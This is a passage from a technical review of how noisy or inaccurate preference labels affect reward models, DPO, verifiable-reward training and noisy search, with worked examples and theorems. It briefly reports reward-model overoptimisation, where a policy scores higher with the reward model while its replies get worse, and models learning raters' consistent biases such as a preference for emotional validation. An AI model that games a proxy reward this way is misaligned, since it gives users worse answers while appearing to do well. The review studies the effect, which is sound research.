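For the smallest reward model, the curve explained 99.2% of the variation in gains without noise and 95.1% with it. These figures measure how well the curve fits, not how much the noise reduced utility. If gains are proportional to √(log M), cutting 300,000 comparisons to 30,000 reduces the gain by only about 10%. By the square law, uniform flips at a 33.6% error rate would reduce it by nearly the same amount. Bradley–Terry noise may reduce it by more or less than that.

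The result depends on stopping at the right number of candidates. The researchers found the peak using the true reward, which a developer doesn't have. A developer who optimises past the peak gets a higher score from the reward model but a worse reply. Under the paper's theory, the distance a policy is allowed to move from its starting point should grow only in proportion to log M. But the theory's guarantee for noisy labels is very weak at realistic sizes. If the noise scale equals the standard deviation of utility, the proof limits the loss from misranking at 300,000 comparisons to about 32,000 standard deviations, far more than any possible gain. The evidence that the law holds with noisy labels therefore comes from the experiments.

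### Weak models and time-limited people

Randomly flipped labels don't reproduce raters' consistent mistakes, which a model can learn along with correct preferences. For example, raters who value emotional validation may prefer a reply that is worse by the intended standard (*CleanRM*, 2026).

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied mistakes closer to these in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*. A small language model provided both the example answers and the preference comparisons for training a larger one. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely, and the models ranged from 2 billion to 70 billion parameters. In each case, they first trained the larger model to imitate the small model's answers, then ran several rounds of DPO on the small model's comparisons.

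Imitating the small model's examples made the larger model more accurate than the small model, although less accurate than correct examples would have made it. DPO on the small model's comparisons then improved the larger model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. When Ye and colleagues replaced those comparisons with correct ones, DPO improved the larger model, even though the model had first been trained on the same flawed examples. The unreliable comparisons were therefore an important cause of DPO's earlier failure.

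Gao and colleagues had found DPO useful even with 45% errors. The most likely reason for the difference is the kind of error. Random flips mostly cancel out, leaving a weak signal in the right direction, but a small model's reasoning errors follow patterns that DPO can learn. Ye and colleagues don't report results by comparison error rate, so their experiment doesn't show an error rate at which DPO stops working.

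This difference also explains why the two studies reached different conclusions about the constant b. In Ye and colleagues' mathematics experiment, a model trained with a small b moved too far towards what its unreliable rater preferred. A large b prevented this, but also kept the model from correcting mistakes it had learned from the examples. DPO helped only slightly, and only within a narrow range of b.

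Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to improve the example answers:

1. Train the model to imitate the current examples.
2. Have it write a new answer to each prompt.
3. Ask the rater to compare the new answer with the existing example, and replace the example if the rater prefers the new one.
4. Train the model again on the updated examples, and repeat.

A wrong comparison now adds one bad example to the dataset instead of pushing the model directly towards a bad answer. Suppose 40% of the existing examples are correct, the model's new answers are correct 50% of the time, and the two are independent. A rater who errs on 30% of the pairs where only one answer is correct raises the share of correct examples to 55%. Even a rater who chooses at random raises it to 45%, because the new answers are better on average. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the model's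 improvement over its teacher rather than from the comparisons.

Label refinement improved the model more than DPO did in all four settings with a small model as the teacher. Ye and colleagues repeated the instruction-following experiment with a 70-billion-parameter learner and with people who wrote the examples and made the comparisons under a time limit. Label refinement again did better than DPO. A developer whose examples and comparisons are both doubtful should at least test label refinement before training on the comparisons with DPO. The experiments provide less evidence about cases where only the comparisons are doubtful.

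### Right-or-wrong rewards

In mathematics, a program can often check an answer and give a reward of 1 or 0 without any comparison. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions, and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 5% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with correct rewards. Training collapsed at 50%. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used wrong reference answers instead and found no safe level. Accuracy fell by 1.5% with 10% wrong answers and by 9.8% when all were wrong. They object that random flips are a poor model of checking programs, which usually make the same mistake every time. Random flips shrink the average signal by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, when learning from comparisons, but the small loss Lv and colleagues measured may not apply there. Their model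 reached 70.2% when they rewarded only phrases typical of careful reasoning, so most of its improvement didn't depend on correct rewards, and a Llama model tolerated errors much less well. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise found that tolerance depends on how well the model can already do the task. Zhu and Kang's percentages don't apply to comparisons either, because a wrong reference answer rewards one particular mistake and leaves most other wrong answers unrewarded, whereas a wrong comparison rewards the worse reply over the better one. If every comparison were wrong, training would teach the model to prefer worse replies, and the loss would be far greater than 9.8%. Their finding that repeated errors do harm even at low rates is more relevant to raters with a consistent bias, but they did not test open-ended tasks, where developers rely on comparisons most.

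## When noisy comparisons help a search leave a local optimum

If the rater never errs, a search that keeps whichever option the rater prefers never leaves the first local optimum it reaches, because every neighbouring option is worse and the rater rejects it. A rater who sometimes picks the worse option can let the search escape. Theorems and simulations confirm that this can shorten a search, but only for certain kinds of error on certain kinds of problem.

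### Errors as a temperature

Write u(x) for the utility of option x. Under Bradley–Terry noise, a rater who compares the current option x with a new option y picks y with probability

1/(1+exp(−β(u(y) − u(x)))) = exp(βu(y)) / (exp(βu(x)) + exp(βu(y))).

The right-hand side is Barker's acceptance rule, which A. A. Barker used in 1965 to simulate a plasma. It is a rule for Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample from a probability distribution using a random walk. In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, Sanborn and Griffiths (2007) noticed that a standard model of human choice matches this rule, and they used people's choices to decide each step of the walk.

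The match shows where the search spends its time. Suppose it stands on each option x with probability proportional to exp(βu(x)), and proposes y from x as often as it proposes x from y. The flow of moves from x to y is then proportional to

exp(βu(x)) · exp(βu(y)) / (exp(βu(x)) + exp(βu(y))).

Swapping x and y leaves this expression unchanged, so the moves in each direction balance and the proportions don't change. If the search can reach any option from any other, it approaches these proportions from every starting point.

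In physics, the probability that a system at temperature T is in a state of energy E is proportional to exp(−E/T). If we treat utility as negative energy, 1/β is the temperature. A noisy rater corresponds to a high temperature, so the search leaves local optima easily but also drifts away from the best option. With an accurate rater the temperature is low, and the time needed to leave a local optimum of depth D grows as exp(βD).

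Adding a random step from a bell curve, or flipping a randomly chosen bit, satisfies the condition on proposals. A language model that writes a new reply at each step usually does not, because it produces some replies far more often than others. If it writes reply y with probability π₀(y) regardless of the current reply, the search samples replies in proportion to π₀(y)·exp(βu(y)). DPO with b = 1 would reach the same distribution, given unlimited comparisons from the same rater.

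A program that knew the utilities would normally use the Metropolis rule instead, which accepts every improvement and accepts a loss of Δ with probability exp(−βΔ). It leads to the same proportions but accepts up to twice as many moves. *A fresh take on 'Barker dynamics' for MCMC* (2020) explains that, for the same proposals, the Metropolis rule also gives the most precise long-run averages. A learner that sees only a rater's choices cannot use the Metropolis rule because it does not know Δ.

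### Three options on a line

Three options are arranged in a row: A with utility 1, B with utility 0, and C with utility 2. The search starts at A and, at each step, proposes the option to the left or right of its current one with probability ½ each. At either end of the row, half the proposals fall outside it, and the search stays where it is. The search can reach C only if the rater first mistakenly prefers B to A.

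Let T_A and T_B be the mean number of comparisons the search needs to reach C from A and from B, and let σ(x) = 1/(1+exp(−x)) as before. From A, each comparison leads to B with probability ½·σ(−β), so

T_A = 2(1 + e^β) + T_B.

From B, the search moves to A with probability ½·σ(β) and to C with probability ½·σ(2β), so

½ · [σ(β) + σ(2β)] · T_B = 1 + ½ · σ(β) · T_A.

Substituting the first equation into the second, and using σ(β)·(1 + e^β) = e^β, gives

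T_B = 2(1 + e^β)(1 + e^(−2β)),

T_A = 2(1 + e^β)(2 + e^(−2β)).

At β = 1, T_A is 2 × 3.718 × 2.135, or about 16.

The chance of standing on C after a given number of comparisons follows by updating the three probabilities one step at a time. If they are a, b and c now, the next values are

a′ = a − ½·σ(−β)·a + ½·σ(β)·b,

c′ = c − ½·σ(−2β)·c + ½·σ(2β)·b,

b′ = 1 − a′ − c′.

Starting from a = 1 and repeating the update 200 or 10,000 times produces the figures below.

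| β | Error rate, A against B | Mean comparisons to reach C | On C after 200 | Visited C within 200 | On C after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 16 | 67% | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 2.6 | 6.9% | 58 | 91% | 97% | 93% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 84 | 87% | 91% | 95% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 1,618 | 12% | 12% | over 99% |
| No errors | 0% | never | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These counts include the steps at the ends of the row that have no neighbour to propose. Leaving them out roughly halves the means.

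With 200 comparisons, the search is most likely to finish on C when β is about 2.6. With 10,000, it finishes on C more often with the β = 6 rater than with any of the noisier ones, because it runs long enough for a rare mistake to occur and then seldom leaves C. The best error rate therefore depends on the number of comparisons, even for one problem and one search method, and a developer who can collect more comparisons should use a more accurate rater.

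The noisiest rater leads the search to C almost every time, but also leads it away again. A learner can avoid most of the loss from leaving C by recording the options it visits and comparing the best candidates repeatedly at the end.

### Why uniform flips behave differently

A rater who is equally likely to err on every comparison confuses C with B as often as A with B. The search therefore leaves C as readily as it leaves A, and in the long run it spends equal time at both. With a 10% error rate, the search takes about 42 comparisons on average to reach C, but after a long run it is at C only 47% of the time, at A 47% and at B 5%. Further comparisons do not improve these odds.

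On a line of options, uniform flips make the search behave as if every step up or down had the same height, so the time it takes to leave a local optimum depends on how many downward steps it must accept in a row. At a 10% error rate, a valley with five downward steps takes thousands of times longer to cross than a valley with one. With Bradley–Terry noise, the time depends much more on the valley's total depth than on the number of steps. A deep valley with a single downward step is therefore easy to cross with uniform flips and hard with Bradley–Terry noise, while the reverse is true of a long, shallow valley.

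### HURDLE, a rugged slope that noise smooths out

The clearest theorem on helpful noise concerns a valley with a single downward step. Sudholt (2018), in *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise*, studied a family of functions called HURDLE, defined on strings of n ones and zeros. A string with z zeros has utility

−⌈z/w⌉ − (z mod w)/w,

where w is the width of a hurdle, ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and z mod w is the remainder after dividing z by w. With w = 4, going from eight zeros to none gives utilities of −2, −2.75, −2.5, −2.25, −1, −1.75, −1.5, −1.25 and 0. Each peak is one unit higher than the last, and beyond it the utility drops once and then climbs steadily to the next.

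The search flips one randomly chosen bit at a time and keeps the new string unless it is worse. Without noise, it almost certainly gets stuck on a peak below the best one. In Sudholt's noise model, each evaluation has probability p of scoring the string as if one random bit were flipped, and the search evaluates both the current and new strings afresh at every step.

On a peak with i zeros, the search proposes a string with one fewer zero with probability i/n. That string is worse, but the search accepts it if noise in the evaluation makes a one count as a zero in the new string, or a zero count as a one in the current string. Either error makes the two strings look equally good. At least one of these errors occurs with probability at least p, so the search steps off the peak towards the best string with probability at least p·i/n.

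It will often climb straight back, since most bits are ones and flipping any of them adds a zero. Sudholt handles this risk by giving each string a score for the estimated time still needed, with an extra charge just past each peak that halves with every further step. The score falls by at least a constant amount per step on average, which bounds the total time. For p up to 1/(6n) and w of at least 2 log n, the expected number of evaluations grows no faster than

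n²/(p·w²) + n log n.

The first term is the time spent waiting for helpful misreadings, and the second is the time an ordinary climb would take without hurdles. When p is at the top of its range and the hurdles are wide enough, the second term dominates and the hurdles add almost no time. The proof depends only on how often the search accepts better and worse neighbours, so it also covers a rater with uniform flips at error rate ε = p.

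Sudholt then ran the search 1,000 times at each noise level on strings of 100 bits with hurdles 14 wide. The search was efficient for values of p between about 0.1% and 6%, but its running time rose sharply from 12.5% upwards. Most of the human error rates estimated earlier are above the useful range. The 11% implied by the MT-bench agreement figures, for example, is between the 6% that worked and the 12.5% that did not.

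Bradley–Terry noise would not help on this problem. The best string is the only one with no zeros, while about 4.4 × 10¹⁶ strings sit on the nearest lower peak, one unit below it. The search samples each string in proportion to exp(βu), so it spends more time on the best string than on that whole peak only if β is above 38. With a rater that accurate, the search would step off a peak less than once in 10¹⁵ comparisons. A noisier rater would let the search leave the peaks, but it would then spend most of its time on the far more numerous mediocre strings.

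Sudholt says noise can help by blurring the landscape so that the search can follow the overall slope, and notes that earlier researchers saw the same effect in continuous problems and called it "annealing of peaks". Many hard scheduling and routing problems are thought to have a suitable landscape, with small local optima scattered over a slope that leads to the best region. The landscape for prompts or robot settings might have this shape too, but a developer would need evidence of that before relying on rater noise to help the search.

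### A slope that leads the wrong way

Noise can also help by slowing a search heading in the wrong direction. Qian, Yu and Zhou (2013), in *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments*, studied a problem called Trap, where utility rises with the number of zeros in a bit string, except that the string with no zeros is by far the best. A search that follows rising utility therefore moves steadily away from the best string. Their search flips each bit with a small probability, so it can in principle reach the best string from any other in one step, but from the all-zeros string it would have to flip every bit at once.

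Qian and colleagues proved that adding a random amount to each score makes the search find the best string sooner on average, as long as the random amounts span a range of no more than 2n. The best string scores at least 2n higher than every other string, so noise of this size never makes the search reject it. But the noise sometimes makes the search reject a step in the wrong direction, so the search stays close to the best string for longer.

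The gain has little practical use, because the expected time without noise grows as nⁿ, which is too long for all but the shortest strings. The simulations used strings of three to five bits. The theorem also requires that the rater make no errors when the gap is largest. Uniform flips don't meet that condition, since the rater would sometimes reject the best string when the search proposed it.

On OneMax, where utility is the number of ones in a string, Qian and colleagues proved that noise never shortens the search. They also tested a family of problems called Jump, which ranges from OneMax to a problem like Trap. With five-bit strings, noise did less harm as the problems became harder, and for the hardest ones it made no difference or helped. They concluded that noise needs attention only when a problem is easy or moderately hard. But a developer seldom knows in advance how hard a problem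 is, and tests on five-bit strings are limited evidence for a general rule.

### When slight noise ruins the same search

LeadingOnes, another standard test problem, counts the ones before the first zero, so 111011 scores three. It has no local optima, because changing the first zero to a one always improves the score. But a single wrong answer can lower the score dramatically. If a string starts with 90 ones and the search accepts a change to the first bit, the score falls from 90 to zero.

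Sudholt proved that a search that flips each bit with probability 1/n takes time of about n² to find the best string without noise. Noise multiplies this time by a factor that grows exponentially with p·n² until p·n² reaches about n. On strings of 100 bits, the average time rose sharply around p = 0.4%, and at 1.6% nearly every run failed to finish within 100,000 steps. That noise level is well within the range where the one-bit search performed well on HURDLE.

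The search that flips each bit independently also benefits from noise on HURDLE when the hurdles are 14 wide, though over a smaller range of noise levels. Noise can therefore help or harm the same algorithm, depending on the problem. With hurdles only 6 wide, this search failed in all but one run because its larger random changes often carried it back to the previous peak, while the search that flips exactly one bit still succeeded.

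A common remedy for noise is to generate several candidates at each step and keep the one that scores best. On LeadingOnes, eight candidates per step kept the search efficient even at p = 25%. On HURDLE, however, the one-bit search with eight candidates failed in almost all runs at the noise levels where a single candidate had worked well, because the extra candidates remove helpful mistakes along with harmful ones.

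Another way to protect a search is to stop evaluating its current option again. Antipov and Doerr (2025), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, analysed LeadingOnes with a search that stores an option's score when it accepts it and reuses that score from then on. If the noise misreads one bit with probability q and the search flips one bit at a time, it needs at most about

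n²·(1 + q)/(1 − q)²

steps. With 10% noise, this bound is only 36% higher than without noise. Stored scores are not always safer, however. Antipov and Doerr cite a method modelled on ant colonies that essentially could not find the shortest path on a map with random delays until it evaluated its options again each time.

A search that relies on preference comparisons has no score to store, so the rater judges the current option again in every comparison. This repeated judging exposes the search to the kind of failure seen on LeadingOnes, but it also lets noise help on HURDLE. If the one-bit search stored a correct score for a peak, it could never cross a hurdle of width four or more, because misreading one bit cannot make the next steps up the far side look as good as the peak.

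### How much noise a trap requires

Mangoubi and Vishnoi (2018) explain in *Convex Optimization with Unbounded Nonconvex Oracles using Simulated Annealing* that a random walk can leave traps of depth D in a reasonable time only if its temperature is at least comparable to D. At that temperature, the walk fluctuates around a level on the order of k·D below the best option, where k is the number of dimensions.

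Escaping traps one unit deep requires a β of about 1. At that β, the 100-dimensional search described earlier hovers 50 units below a rounded peak, so noise helps only if the search starts much more than 50 units below the best option or if something reduces the noise later. This rules out many realistic cases. The traps must be shallow compared with the whole climb, and even shallower when there are more dimensions.

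Sometimes no fixed temperature is suitable. Mangoubi and Vishnoi study a learner that must find the bottom of a bowl-shaped function but sees only a distorted copy, with dents that get deeper further from the bottom. At any fixed temperature, the walk is either too hot to settle near the bottom or so cold that it takes far too long to leave the deep dents. They therefore use simulated annealing, which starts hot and cools gradually. They prove that it gets close to the bottom in a reasonable time if the dents are shallow enough relative to the height at which they occur.

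A rater with a fixed β does not follow such a schedule. But a developer can lower the temperature by asking more than once. If the learner repeats each comparison until one option leads by m votes, and the answers are independent, the better option wins with probability

1/(1+exp(−mβΔ)).

Repeating a comparison until one option leads by m answers is equivalent to asking a Bradley–Terry rater with β multiplied by m. Starting with m = 1 and raising it over time turns an ordinary search into simulated annealing. Near ties need the most answers, about m² each. Taking a majority vote over a fixed number of answers also lowers the temperature, but by an amount that varies with the gap between the options.

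### Why stored labels do not qualify

Noise helps a search leave a local optimum only if each comparison the search makes has a new chance of being wrong. A reward model fitted to stored comparisons combines the raters' errors into one fixed set of scores. If training on those scores reaches a local optimum, the raters' past errors can't help it leave. Those errors may remove a local optimum from the scores, but they may equally well add one.

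Uniform label flips shrink the gaps between scores, which leaves the trained policy more varied, as a higher temperature would. A developer with accurate labels can get the same variety by raising the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and can lower that penalty later.

Noisy comparisons can help a search leave a local optimum only if the search keeps asking for new answers, the rater's mistakes vary between them, and the learner acts on individual answers. A language model that always outputs its most probable answer repeats its mistakes, so it acts as an error-free rater for a slightly different utility, and the search will get stuck on that utility's local optima instead. PEBBLE collects new comparisons throughout training, but its reward models average over all of them, so a single wrong answer rarely changes the policy's direction.

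### Evidence from people and vision-language models

Several groups have used real raters as the acceptance step, mostly to study the raters themselves. Sanborn and Griffiths asked people to choose which of two items belonged to a category. Hsu, Martin and colleagues (2019) later adapted the method for items that do not lie on a continuous scale, in *Identifying category representations for complex stimuli using discrete Markov chain Monte Carlo with people*.

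The original method assumed that people choose each item with a probability equal to their belief that it is the right one. Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Gibbs Sampling with People* that the method also works if people always choose the option that seems better at the time, but how good each option seems varies randomly. If that variation has a suitable distribution, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. When different people make successive choices, the variation can include differences in taste as well as mistakes.

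Harrison and colleagues write that "some noise is still desirable because it helps drive exploration", but their experiments do not show a gain from noise. In one, people searched for colours that matched words such as "lavender" and "sunset", using either pairwise choices or a slider that adjusted one feature of the colour at a time. In a third version, each move followed the average of ten people's slider positions, which reduced the noise. A separate group of 322 people rated the resulting colours, giving the averaged version the highest ratings and the pairwise version the lowest.

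This is weak evidence against helpful noise, because each word probably has one main region of suitable colours, so a search has few local optima to escape. Musical chords would have been a better test, since pleasant chords form many separate peaks, but Harrison and colleagues did not vary the amount of noise in their chord experiment, which ran 50 searches from random starting points.

*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) used vision-language models as the raters. It credits the work with people and earlier experiments in which language models judged text. Four models made 2,000 choices in each of ten searches for every target, such as an "intelligent" face. The models ran at their default sampling settings, so each could give different answers to the same question. The study used the searches to map what the models associate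 with each target (eyeglasses, for intelligence). It did not test whether noise improved the search.

The closest test of a practical search comes from robotics. *Optimizing Algorithms From Pairwise User Preferences* (Keselman, Shih and colleagues, 2023) introduced SortCMA, which draws a batch of candidate settings from a bell curve, sorts them by asking a rater to compare pairs, and shifts the curve towards the best ones. The researchers used it to tune a depth camera with 35 settings and a robot that moves through crowds.

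Keselman and colleagues also ran SortCMA on four artificial functions, giving each comparison the same chance of being flipped, at a range of error rates below 50%. One of these, Ackley's function, is a standard test with many local optima, so a benefit from noise could have appeared there. They report that SortCMA converged quickly despite the errors, but not that errors improved any result. The largest losses often came from the final sort, in which a noisy rater had to pick the best option from all the batches. SortCMA already explores by generating varied candidates, so it probably has little to gain from a rater's mistakes.

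No published experiment seems to show that human raters' errors help a search escape a local optimum. A fair test would run the same search with the same number of comparisons on a problem with known local optima, and vary only the raters' accuracy, for example by changing how long they can look at each pair.

### Exploring on purpose

A developer can help a search escape a local optimum without an inaccurate rater by having it sometimes compare options that are further apart. In the three-option example, suppose the rater never errs and the search compares its current option with the one two places away in 10% of steps. The search then reaches C after 10 steps on average and never leaves. With the best noisy rater in the table, the search needed 16 comparisons to reach C and was there only 67% of the time in the long run.

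Sudholt also repeats a general argument from Akimoto and colleagues that noise cannot improve the best possible algorithm for a problem. If it did, the algorithm could add the noise itself and do better. For uniform flips, the argument applies directly to preference comparisons. A learner with an accurate rater can reverse some answers at random, at any rate it likes, and stop once the search has reached a good region, whereas a learner with an inaccurate rater can remove the errors only by collecting more answers.

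The argument is less complete for Bradley–Terry noise, because the learner would need to know the utility gap to imitate that noise. In principle, a learner could also search more efficiently by estimating the sizes of the gaps from how often the rater errs. But it could get the same information by asking an accurate rater how strong each preference is.

The best way to explore depends on the problem. On HURDLE without noise, a search that flips each bit independently must change at least w bits at once to cross a hurdle of width w, which takes time that grows as n^w for n bits. With 100 bits and hurdles 14 wide, that is on the order of 10²⁸ steps. Occasionally accepting a slightly worse neighbour works far better there, but larger jumps or new random starting points may work better on other problems. Developers rarely know the landscape beforehand, so a sensible first test is to run the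 search from several starting points. If repeated comparisons show that the runs end at options of clearly different quality, local optima are a likely cause, and it is worth adding exploration while keeping the rater as accurate as possible.

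## Other cases in which less accurate feedback gave better results

Noisy answers can help a search leave a local optimum because they act like a higher temperature. Researchers have also found that less accurate feedback can help for reasons unrelated to local optima. A rater's mistakes can reveal how much better one option is than another, and a reward model that ranks fewer pairs correctly can sometimes train a policy faster.

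### What mistakes reveal about the size of a gap

Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the options. If the rater instead follows a Bradley–Terry model with a known β, the learner can also infer how much better one option is than another from how often the rater picks the worse one.

Fisher information measures how precisely it can do this. After n independent answers, the best estimate of Δ has a standard error of about 1/√(n·I), where I is the information in one answer. Write q for the probability that the rater picks the better option. I is the average squared slope of the answer's log-probability as Δ changes. The slope is β(1−q) for a correct answer and −βq for a wrong one, so

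I = q·β²(1−q)² + (1−q)·β²q² = β²q(1−q).

For a given pair, β can be too high as well as too low. If it is very high, the rater makes too few mistakes for the learner to estimate their rate, and if it is very low, the error rate stays near 50% whatever the gap. A comparison is most informative about the gap Δ when βΔ = 2/(2q−1), which gives βΔ ≈ 2.4 and an error rate of about 8%.

| βΔ | Error rate | Comparisons for a standard error of 10% of Δ |
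|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 1,700 |
| 1 | 27% | 510 |
| 2 | 12% | 240 |
| 2.4 | 8.3% | 230 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 250 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 600 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 22,000 |

The peak appears when raters with different β judge the same pair. For a single rater, the information is highest at a tie, where it equals β²/4, and is about 70% lower at βΔ = 2.4. Noise also doesn't help in finding out which option is better. By the square law, a rater with an 8.3% error rate needs 1.4 times as many comparisons for this as a perfect rater.

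The sizes of gains and losses matter when a policy has to weigh one against the other. The gamble described earlier is worth taking if the win is worth 11 but not if the win is worth 9. A rater with β = 0.24 wrongly prefers the safe option to the win 6.7% of the time when the win is worth 11 and 10.3% of the time when it is worth 9. Separating those rates by two standard errors takes about 230 comparisons. With β = 1, the error rates are about one in 60,000 and one in 8,100, and separating them equally well takes about 25,000 comparisons.

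Knox and colleagues prove that error-free comparisons can also leave the best policy undetermined in tasks where nothing happens by chance. Suppose a robot can finish a task in one direct step, with a penalty of 10, or in two ordinary steps. Raters compare clips of single steps, and they prefer an ordinary step to the direct one whether its penalty is 4 or 6. But the two-step route has a total penalty of 8 in the first case and 12 in the second, so the best route changes even though the raters' answers stay the same.

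A similar result holds for learners that watch people act instead of asking for comparisons. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) considers a choice between two actions where the same action is better under every reward function the person might have. A perfectly rational person always takes that action, so the choice gives the learner no information about the reward function. A person with Bradley–Terry noise sometimes takes the worse action, at a rate that depends on the reward function and can identify it completely. The theorem assumes that the learner knows this rate exactly, but in practice learning it takes many observations.

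Consistent mistakes can be informative too. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, Chan and colleagues found that drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically under all four. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently enough from one reward function to another to remove about half of the learner's uncertainty about which one they had.

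### Noise in one-bit measurements

Engineers face the same problem with sensors that record only whether a signal is above a threshold. A preference comparison is also a one-bit measurement. A Bradley–Terry rater behaves as if they added random noise, with a spread proportional to 1/β, to Δ and reported only the sign of the sum.

*1-Bit Matrix Completion* (Davenport, Plan and colleagues, 2012) studies tables of opinions, such as users' views of films, in which the learner sees only a thumbs up or thumbs down for some entries. The learner must estimate how strong each opinion is, assuming that a few shared factors explain the whole table. Without noise this is impossible, even if the learner sees a thumbs up or thumbs down for every entry. If each opinion is a user's number multiplied by a film's number, any other numbers with the same signs produce the same thumbs up and thumbs down. *An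 overview of low-rank matrix recovery from incomplete observations* (2016) notes more simply that multiplying every opinion by the same positive constant changes no observation.

With suitable noise, the learner can recover the strengths. Let α be the largest possible strength and σ the standard deviation of bell-curve noise. For a table of fixed size and n observed entries, Davenport and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average squared error proportional to

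(α/σ + 1) · exp(α²/(2σ²)) · σα / √n.

Raising σ from α/2 to α divides this limit by about 3.4, as much as collecting 11 times as many entries would. The limit is lowest when σ is about 1.3α and rises again with more noise. Simulations with 500 rows and 500 columns showed the same pattern, with large errors when there was very little noise or a lot of it.

Davenport and colleagues also prove that when the noise is about as large as the opinions, a thumbs up or down is almost as informative as a noisy numerical score. An exact score would be better than either, so noise only makes up for information lost by reducing each opinion to one bit.

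The kind of noise matters. *High Dimensional Statistical Estimation under Uniformly Dithered One-bit Quantization* (2022) describes noise added before the threshold as indispensable for this problem and distinguishes it from random flips of the finished answers. Uniform flips are of the second kind, and because they occur equally often at every gap, their frequency gives no information about the gap's size.

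### Objections to relying on the noise

Knox and colleagues call it "an undesirable crutch" for a learner to depend on noise with an exact Bradley–Terry form. People's mistakes may not have that form, and a small departure from it can badly distort the estimates. Suppose the rater also reverses 2% of their answers by mistake, whatever the gap, and the learner's model doesn't account for this. The learner then estimates βΔ as 3.9 for a pair whose true value is 10, and as 3.6 for a pair whose true value is 5. The estimated gaps are nearly equal although one true gap is twice the other, and more data does not correct the error. The distortion is smaller near the peak, where a true value of 2.4 is estimated as 2.2.

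Chan and colleagues found that using the wrong model of a person's errors can make a learner's estimates worse than if it had ignored the person's demonstrations. This sometimes happened when their learner treated people's consistent biases as random noise.

*Matrix Completion from One-Bit Dither Samples* (2023) similarly objects to using natural noise in one-bit measurement because that noise is "not under our control". The alternative is to add a deliberate disturbance, called dither. In the paper's experiments, the best kind of dither depended on how the true values were distributed.

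A developer could do something similar with comparisons by adding a known bonus to one option, such as asking whether the rater would still choose A if B came with $5. If the rater never errs, each answer halves the range of possible gaps, so seven answers narrow it to less than 1% of its original width. That is far fewer than the 230 comparisons in the table, but the method requires a bonus of known utility. Money may work for a purchase, but there is no obvious equivalent for the quality of a chatbot's reply.

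Knox and colleagues instead propose that raters judge decisions rather than outcomes. They measure this by regret, which is how much worse the decisions in a clip are than the best ones available. In the gamble, a rater who judges by regret prefers the risk when a win is worth 11, even if the clip shows a loss, and prefers the safe option when a win is worth 9. Knox and colleagues prove that such comparisons identify the best policies with or without noise. However, the rater has to recognise a good decision, which may be hard in an unfamiliar task.

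### The accuracy paradox

Reward models provide a different example of less accurate feedback giving better results. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, found that language models improved most when the reward models training them were only moderately accurate. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

They trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers varied the accuracy of these reward models by training them for different lengths of time. Another reward model for each quality evaluated the results.

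| Quality | Accuracy of the reward models | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

The best policy for each quality came from a reward model of moderate accuracy. Chen, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models had overfitted. They also found that, during training, the reward model that produced the best policy gave more varied scores than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness but less varied scores for factuality, so variety alone does not explain the result.

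The evidence for a paradox is weak. The judges were barely more accurate than the best reward models and were wrong on 22–30% of test cases, so a higher score from a judge may not mean a better answer. The researchers also compared many reward models to find the best result. If several of them worked about equally well, the winner would usually not be the most accurate one, just by chance. The later experiment by Lv and colleagues, with larger models, showed the opposite pattern.

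### Reward variance

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain more clearly how an accurate reward model can train a policy badly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but policy-gradient training, which makes replies more likely if they score above the policy's average, also depends on how far apart the scores are. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores among the replies that the policy writes to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such replies.

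Suppose a policy writes reply A half the time, reply B half the time, and reply C almost never.

| Reply | True utility | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |

Model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly. Model 2 wrongly ranks C above A, so its accuracy is 67%. But model 1 gives nearly the same score to the two replies that the policy writes.

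In the simplest kind of policy, each reply has its own adjustable number, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. Policy-gradient training changes the number for reply y at a rate

π(y) · (r(y) − r̄),

where π(y) is the reply's probability, r(y) is its score, and r̄ is the policy's average score. If δ is the difference between the scores of B and A, the logarithm of the odds of B against A grows at a rate of 2·π(A)·π(B)·δ. Raising B from 50% to 90% then takes about 6.6/δ units of training time, which is 660 units with model 1 and 6.6 with model 2. Model 2's mistake does little harm because the policy almost never writes C.

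With a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the small gap remains a problem however long training runs. At a penalty weight of 0.05, training with model 1 can never raise the share of B above 55%, while training with model 2 brings it close to 100%.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version for language models. If V is the average reward variance at the start, increasing average utility by a given amount takes time at least of order V^(−1/3). Low variance makes the gradient small and prevents it from growing quickly.

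For the simple policy above, they also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model gives a very high score to one good reply and ranks nearly everything else wrongly. The best reward model can also differ between policies, because each policy produces different replies. These theorems assume exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from samples. Multiplying all the scores by a large number therefore doesn't easily fix slow training, because it multiplies the sampling error too.

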